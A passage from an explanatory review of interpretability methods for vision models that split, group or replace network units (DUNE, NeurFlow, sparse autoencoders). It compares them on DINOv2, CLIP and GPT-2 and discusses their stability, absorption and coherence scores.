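To restore one concept per unit, replacement units have to separate concepts that share a unit and gather each concept spread over several units into one. They also have to preserve what the network computes, since otherwise they describe a slightly different network. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the others. If a layer has one unit for cats and cars and a hundred units for dogs, splitting the cat-and-car unit leaves the dog concept spread over a hundred units.

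### Splitting a mixed unit

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) clusters the examples that activate a unit most and looks for directions in the layer that fit the separate concepts. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) clusters the examples by which units in the previous layer were responsible for the activation. Both methods split a unit into parts only in the analysis and leave the network unchanged. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers therefore can't intervene directly on one of the parts.

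In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split a channel into several new channels in the network itself by dividing its incoming weights among them. But their method needs class labels and leaves a remainder channel with no clear meaning.

DUNE ("disentangling units with no error") also divides the weights, but without labels. Like PURE and the method of Hesse and colleagues, it assumes that if a unit responds to both dogs and violins, different units in the previous layer activate it for each.

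The method starts by collecting the positions where a unit is most active. For DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues took two random patches from each ImageNet training picture and kept the 400,000 that activated the unit most. That is about a sixth of the sampled patches, far more than the handful of top pictures that human raters usually see.

For each of these positions, DUNE then computes how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. Suppose the mixed unit has three inputs with weights (2, 1, 1). A dog patch produces the inputs (1, 1, 0) and a violin patch produces (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of (2, 1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1, 1) for the violin. These add up to activations of 3 and 2. DUNE rescales both contribution vectors to length 1, giving (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), so that the next step compares the relative contributions of the inputs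 regardless of how strongly the unit responded.

HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups similar contribution lists, leaves out ambiguous ones, and determines the number of groups from the data. If it finds only one group, DUNE doesn't split the unit. In one DINOv2 run, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units (88%). The share of units that mix unrelated concepts could be lower, because a dog unit could also be split into one cluster for heads and another for flanks.

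DUNE then creates a subunit for each cluster and divides the original weights among them. For each input, it compares the clusters' average contributions. If the largest is still ahead after multiplication by a margin ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. (With three or more clusters, a few of them can also win an input together.)

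With ρ = 0.5, the dog subunit gets all of the first input's weight, and the violin subunit gets all of the third's. They split the second input's weight equally because the violin's 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.35 is less than the dog's 0.45. The weights (2, 1, 1) therefore become (2, 0.5, 0) for the dog subunit and (0, 0.5, 1) for the violin subunit.

| Inputs | Original unit | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Sum of subunits |
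|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), a dog | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 1), a violin | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The sum is exact for every input because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights. DUNE divides the unit's constant term in the same way. It also tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that best separates the clusters.

Any division of the weights allows exact recovery, so exact recovery is no evidence that the parts mean anything. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared DUNE's subunits with subunits made by dividing the weights at random. The random subunits were much less coherent, so DUNE's clusters capture something real about how the unit works.

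The subunits have to be added up before any nonlinearity, though. If two subunits have the values 3 and −1, their sum is 2, but applying a ReLU to each one first would give a total of 3. So although DUNE shows where a mixed signal came from, the next layer still receives only the sum, and it responds the same way to a 2 produced by a violin as to a 2 produced by a faint dog.

### How DUNE compares with its rivals

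Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several other methods on the last block of DINOv2. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had eight times as many dictionary items as the layer has units. Semi-NMF is an older method that rebuilds activations as non-negative combinations of directions.

| Method | Coherence of top images | Prediction from one concept | Comparisons won | Accuracy | Variation rebuilt |
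|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Top-K SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47.4 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

The first column gives the similarity, measured with DINOv2, among the 100 images that activate a unit most. For the second, the researchers describe each unit by a single concept, use that concept to predict the unit's activation on new images, and correlate the predictions with the real activations. The third shows how often a vote among three vision-language models chose the method's grid of nine top images over another such grid. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet images classified correctly when the rebuilt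 activations replace the real ones.

DUNE has the best combination of scores and is the only method in the table that leaves the network's output unchanged. Semi-NMF won more of the visual comparisons than DUNE, but it rebuilds little more than half of the variation, and on another transformer it won only 46.6% of the comparisons, against 79.1% for DUNE. The JumpReLU SAE rebuilds the activations almost perfectly, but its items are less coherent than the original units.

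The coherence score has its own bias towards methods that cluster DINOv2's activations, because it measures similarity with those same activations. When Bağcı and colleagues built units directly from such clusters, the units beat DUNE on coherence but did much worse at prediction from one concept.

Of these measures, prediction from one concept most directly tests whether each unit matches a single concept, and even DUNE's score is low. Its correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the rest could come from noise in the estimates of which concepts a picture contains, or from the lack of a suitable word, but a typical subunit is still far from being a detector for one nameable thing.

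Splitting units also does not gather a concept spread over several units into one. DUNE treats each unit separately, so if 50 units respond partly to dogs, it can produce 50 dog subunits. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing strongly correlated subunits, but the remaining ones would no longer add up exactly to the original units.

An experiment using DUNE on image captions suggests that concepts remain spread over several subunits. The researchers tried to remove one object from the descriptions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words, by switching off the subunits that supported that object. They scored each setting by multiplying the share of target objects removed by the share of other objects kept. DUNE's best score was 38.9 out of 100, higher than that of any rival. If removal and retention were equally successful, each would be about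 62%. To reach 38.9, the researchers had to switch off every subunit that gave the object any positive support. Switching off only the subunits that supplied 80% of the support scored 36.3. Many of the extra subunits may have contributed very little, but no single subunit accounted for an object such as a cake.

### Grouping units

The opposite approach leaves mixed units whole and explains groups of them. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) build these groups automatically for one class at a time. They argue that no single mixed unit is enough for a network to detect a concept reliably, so the network probably uses groups.

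NeurFlow starts with the output unit for a class, such as "dog". It cuts pictures of that class into patches of different sizes and finds the patches that activate the unit most. It then looks for the core units, the few units in the previous layer whose removal would most change which patches those are. If removing one set of units leaves eight of the top ten patches in place and removing another leaves two, the second set matters more to what the unit responds to.

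Testing every set of units would take too long, so NeurFlow estimates each unit's importance with integrated gradients, which raise a unit's activation in small steps from zero to its real value and add up the effects on the target. This helps with duplicates, because if a target's activation is the sum of two identical units, each gets credit for its half. Cao and colleagues report that removing units with higher absolute importance changes the target's top patches more.

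NeurFlow repeats this procedure for each core unit, layer by layer down the network. It then clusters each unit's top patches into themes, such as dog faces and round objects, and groups units with similar themes. Because it compares themes separately, it doesn't have to treat a mixed unit as an average of unrelated things. The links between groups show how much the units in one layer contribute to the themes in the next.

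To test whether such groups are useful, Cao and colleagues examined biases that other researchers had suspected in ImageNet models. They ablated the core units related to the biased features by masking them, and report that the results confirmed the biases.

NeurFlow groups units that respond to similar patches, so it puts duplicates and near-duplicates together. It would probably put units for a dog's head and units for its flank in different groups because the patches look different, even though both support "dog". A unit that lowers the "dog" score could still be a core unit, since NeurFlow ranks importance by absolute value, but it would be grouped with units that respond to similar patches. The groups are therefore more likely to match visual patterns than whole concepts. NeurFlow doesn't alter the network, but its explanation covers only the core units.

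### Learning new units

A sparse autoencoder doesn't keep the old units at all. It turns a layer's list of activations, *v*, into a new list *a* in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *v* from it:

*a* = ReLU(*E*(*v* − *b*))

*v*′ = *Da* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of weights and *b* is a list of constants. Each entry of *a* is the activity of one dictionary item, and the matching column of *D* is that item's direction. Training minimises

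|*v* − *v*′|² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ,

where the first part penalises errors and the second penalises activity. Top-K autoencoders drop the second part and simply keep the *K* most active items. Nothing in the objective refers to concepts. The hope is that if the layer holds more features than it has units, and each picture contains only a few of them, the cheapest way to rebuild the activations will be to use one item per feature.

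Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on CLIP. They trained the autoencoders on the list of numbers that CLIP uses to summarise each ImageNet picture, at several depths in the network. To score an item, they compared the pictures in pairs and averaged the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activate the item strongly:

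MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Here *a*ₙ is the item's activation on picture *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of pictures *n* and *m* according to DINOv2. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but items that are rarely active could not then reach the scores it reports.)

The best of CLIP's original values scored 0.01 at every depth. In BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the most active items across a batch of pictures, the best item scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the dictionary had as many items as the layer has values, and 1.00 when the dictionary was 64 times as large. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, scored higher at the smallest size, with 0.83 to 0.86 at three of the depths. Even the smallest dictionaries scored far higher than the original values, which suggests that sparsity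 matters as well as dictionary size.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the score penalises any unit that is active on most pictures. Suppose ten of 1,000 pictures show dogs, and a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on those ten and 0.5 on the rest, which can happen if its usual value lies halfway between its minimum and maximum. Pairs of dogs then make up 0.035% of the total weight, and the unit scores about the same as random pictures would. If its activation were 0 on the rest, pairs of dogs would make up all of the weight. The original values in CLIP are rarely at their minimum, while autoencoder items are at zero most of the time, so the items would score better even if both had equally coherent top pictures.

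The coherence score for DINOv2 used only the top 100 images. The original units scored 36, and the better autoencoders scored between 48 and 57. This score measures similarity differently from the one that rose from 0.01 to 1.00, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the improvement on DINOv2 seems real and much smaller.

Both studies also use a weak baseline, because the ReLU argument for single units doesn't apply to CLIP's summaries or the outputs of DINOv2's blocks. Neurons in the middle of the MLP would be a harder test, because Dravid and colleagues found neurons there that recur across networks.

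Pach and colleagues checked their score against people's judgments. They showed 71 online workers pairs of picture sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The answers agreed with the score 79% of the time, rising from 56% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 94% for pairs with the scores furthest apart. They also fed altered activations to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP. Changing a single item could insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language model. So at least some items have the effect that their top pictures suggest.

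### What the dictionary leaves out

In the DINOv2 comparison, only the JumpReLU autoencoder rebuilt much more than 90% of the variation. With the better autoencoders, using the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by one to three points. That loss is small for most purposes, but it means the dictionary only approximates the network, and the part it leaves out could be what an engineer needs to explain a rare mistake.

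The missing part can contain whole features, at least in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items. They inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item that only duplicated something in the smaller dictionary would be counted twice, which should make the reconstruction worse. Items that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller one had missed.

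A dictionary can also contain items that never activate. These take up room without representing anything, so training often includes a correction for them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models, treats an item as dead once it has been inactive for more than 20 batches in a row, then trains it to reconstruct whatever the active items missed. In the DINOv2 comparison, Bağcı and colleagues left items that never activated out of the coherence scores. This is reasonable because such items have no top images, but it means a dictionary can score well on coherence even if a large part of it is unused.

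### One concept, several items

Sparsity can also split a concept that a smaller dictionary would keep whole. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six items, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to rebuild a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine items, one for each combination of colour and shape, and rebuild the same square with a single item. Both rebuild every picture perfectly.

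The larger dictionary scores better on the training objective. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. To rebuild the activation for a blue square, separate items must each be active at 1, which gives an activity penalty of 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between them needs an activity of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. But the larger dictionary then has three items that each respond to one kind of blue shape and no item for "blue" itself, just as a layer might have several units that each respond to one kind of dog.

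Real dictionaries contain such combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the item directions of the first and found that many could be broken down further. The second autoencoder split an item for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They had expected larger dictionaries to divide general items into more specific ones, but they also found items that each resembled several items of a smaller dictionary.

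Absorption is a related problem in which a general item stops firing where a specific one does. Suppose a dictionary has one item for "dog" and another for "terrier". If the direction of the terrier item already includes what terriers share with other dogs, the dog item isn't needed on terriers, and leaving it off reduces activity. Judging by its top pictures, the dog item then looks like a dog detector, but it misses every terrier, and an auditor relying on it to find all dogs would get no warning of this.

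*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains both effects by comparing the set of inputs that activate an item with the set of inputs that show a concept. Its theorems also show that some concepts can't have an item of their own in a ReLU autoencoder, because each item is active on one side of a flat boundary. For example, if three breeds lie along a line, with terriers at 1, spaniels at 2 and greyhounds at 3, one item can pick out terriers by being active below 1.5, and another can pick out greyhounds by being active above 2.5. No single item can pick out spaniels, but two can do so together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. No set of items can pick out terriers and greyhounds but not spaniels by being active together, because items that are all active on both breeds are also all active on spaniels.

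These theorems are about what a dictionary could represent, and training may not find even the arrangements that are possible. The evidence for combined items and missing features comes from language models. The closest result in vision is the same paper's earlier finding that, in ReLU autoencoders, groups of items matched most concepts better than single items did. Single items in Top-K autoencoders often did better still. Vision probably has the same problems, because the training objective is the same and pictures contain many combinations, such as red cars and striped cats.

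### Dictionaries that change when retrained

If the items were the network's own features, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should find them again. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2. They trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same data, matched items across runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity.

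| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE (ReLU with an activity penalty) | 13% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 51% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 59% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 78% |
| Top-K SAE | 81% |
| Archetypal SAE | 87% |
| DUNE | 92% |

DUNE's figure comes from a slightly easier test, because DUNE has no random start and its subunits only have to match other subunits of the same original unit. Even so, instability is clearly a problem in vision networks, and it varies widely between types of autoencoder.

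The same average can result from most items returning exactly while a few disappear, or from all of them shifting a little. To track individual items, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted an item as reappearing if another run had an item with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

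Vanilla autoencoders were the least stable type on DINOv2 but the most stable on GPT-2, where 81% of the items reappeared almost every time. The difference may come from how well training worked, since the DINOv2 version reconstructed only 48% of the variation and the GPT-2 version 83%. Whatever the cause, a ranking of autoencoders from language models may not hold for vision models.

Items can be interpretable without being stable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the items still got high scores from an automatic test of interpretability, but few of them reappeared in other runs. The same control would be easy to run in vision. If autoencoders trained on an untrained DINOv2 also produced coherent sets of top pictures, the coherence scores would be weaker evidence of what the trained network had learned.

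### How much instability matters

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable items are mostly unimportant. They removed four unstable items for every stable one, because unstable items are active less often. Removing the stable items still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable items tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. These results don't establish whether unstable items in a vision dictionary would be equally minor, since images have no direct counterpart to a word fragment.

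They also found that although the directions of individual unstable items change from run to run, together they occupy much the same part of the layer's space. The triangle of three features in two units shows how this can happen. One run could learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane using only non-negative activity. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them would count as found again.

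Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on 100 made-up features, placing 20 in a shared plane and spreading the others over 32 dimensions. The autoencoders recovered the spread-out features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs tended to find the same plane.

This reply supports the dictionary as a description of the layer, but not the idea that each item matches one concept. If several sets of directions describe a plane equally well, there is no reason to single out any one direction in it as a unit, and the plane is a small distributed code within the dictionary.

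Better training can make the dictionary items more stable. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced autoencoders that follow the earlier rule that every direction must be an average of real activations. They were the most stable autoencoders on DINOv2, but they rebuilt 85% of the variation, compared with 89% for the Top-K version. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the items from several runs, removed near-copies and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary rebuilt GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary one. The further training made some items less reproducible again, so the unstable directions apparently have some use.

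Even when a dictionary is stable, researchers still have to show that its items match concepts and that the network uses them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gives the same answer every time, but on DINOv2 its directions were less coherent than the original units.

Leask and colleagues doubt that a larger autoencoder will ever find one correct and complete set of units, but they think the method is still useful if researchers try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. For example, a researcher checking whether a network confuses huskies with wolves would want an autoencoder large enough to have a unit for each, while a smaller one might work better for checking for animals in general.

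### Which mismatches return

The new units are an improvement if we read the table of units and concepts by row. A DUNE subunit or an autoencoder item usually responds to a narrower range of things than an original unit does, so its best label is more informative. Mixing is less common, although the weak predictions from a single concept suggest that it hasn't disappeared.

Replacement units improve the match from concepts to units much less than the match from units to concepts, and may not improve it at all. A concept can still lack a dictionary item because the dictionary is too small, and a larger dictionary can replace a general item with several specific ones. DUNE multiplies the number of subunits that respond to the same concept. Of the three approaches, only grouping is meant to solve this problem, and it does so by matching a concept to a group of units instead of a single unit.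 Some dictionary items never activate, so there are again units with no concept.

Part of the remaining mismatch depends on the vocabulary of concept labels, as it did for the original units. If a dictionary has separate items for terriers' heads and greyhounds' heads, "dog" is spread over several items, but a more specific vocabulary could give each item its own label. Vocabulary explains absorption less well, because "dogs other than terriers" describes a side effect of training an autoencoder and probably not something the network itself represents.

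Studies of replacement units have mostly measured how coherent each unit's top images are. Net2Vec's method would measure how many units each concept needs. Researchers could take a concept such as "dog" and count the units needed to reach 90% of full performance on new images, first with the neurons in the middle of DINOv2's MLP, then with DUNE subunits, and then with items from dictionaries of several sizes. If the count fell towards one, the replacement units would be gathering the concept into fewer units. If it stayed the same or rose as the dictionary grew, they would only be dividing the concept differently.
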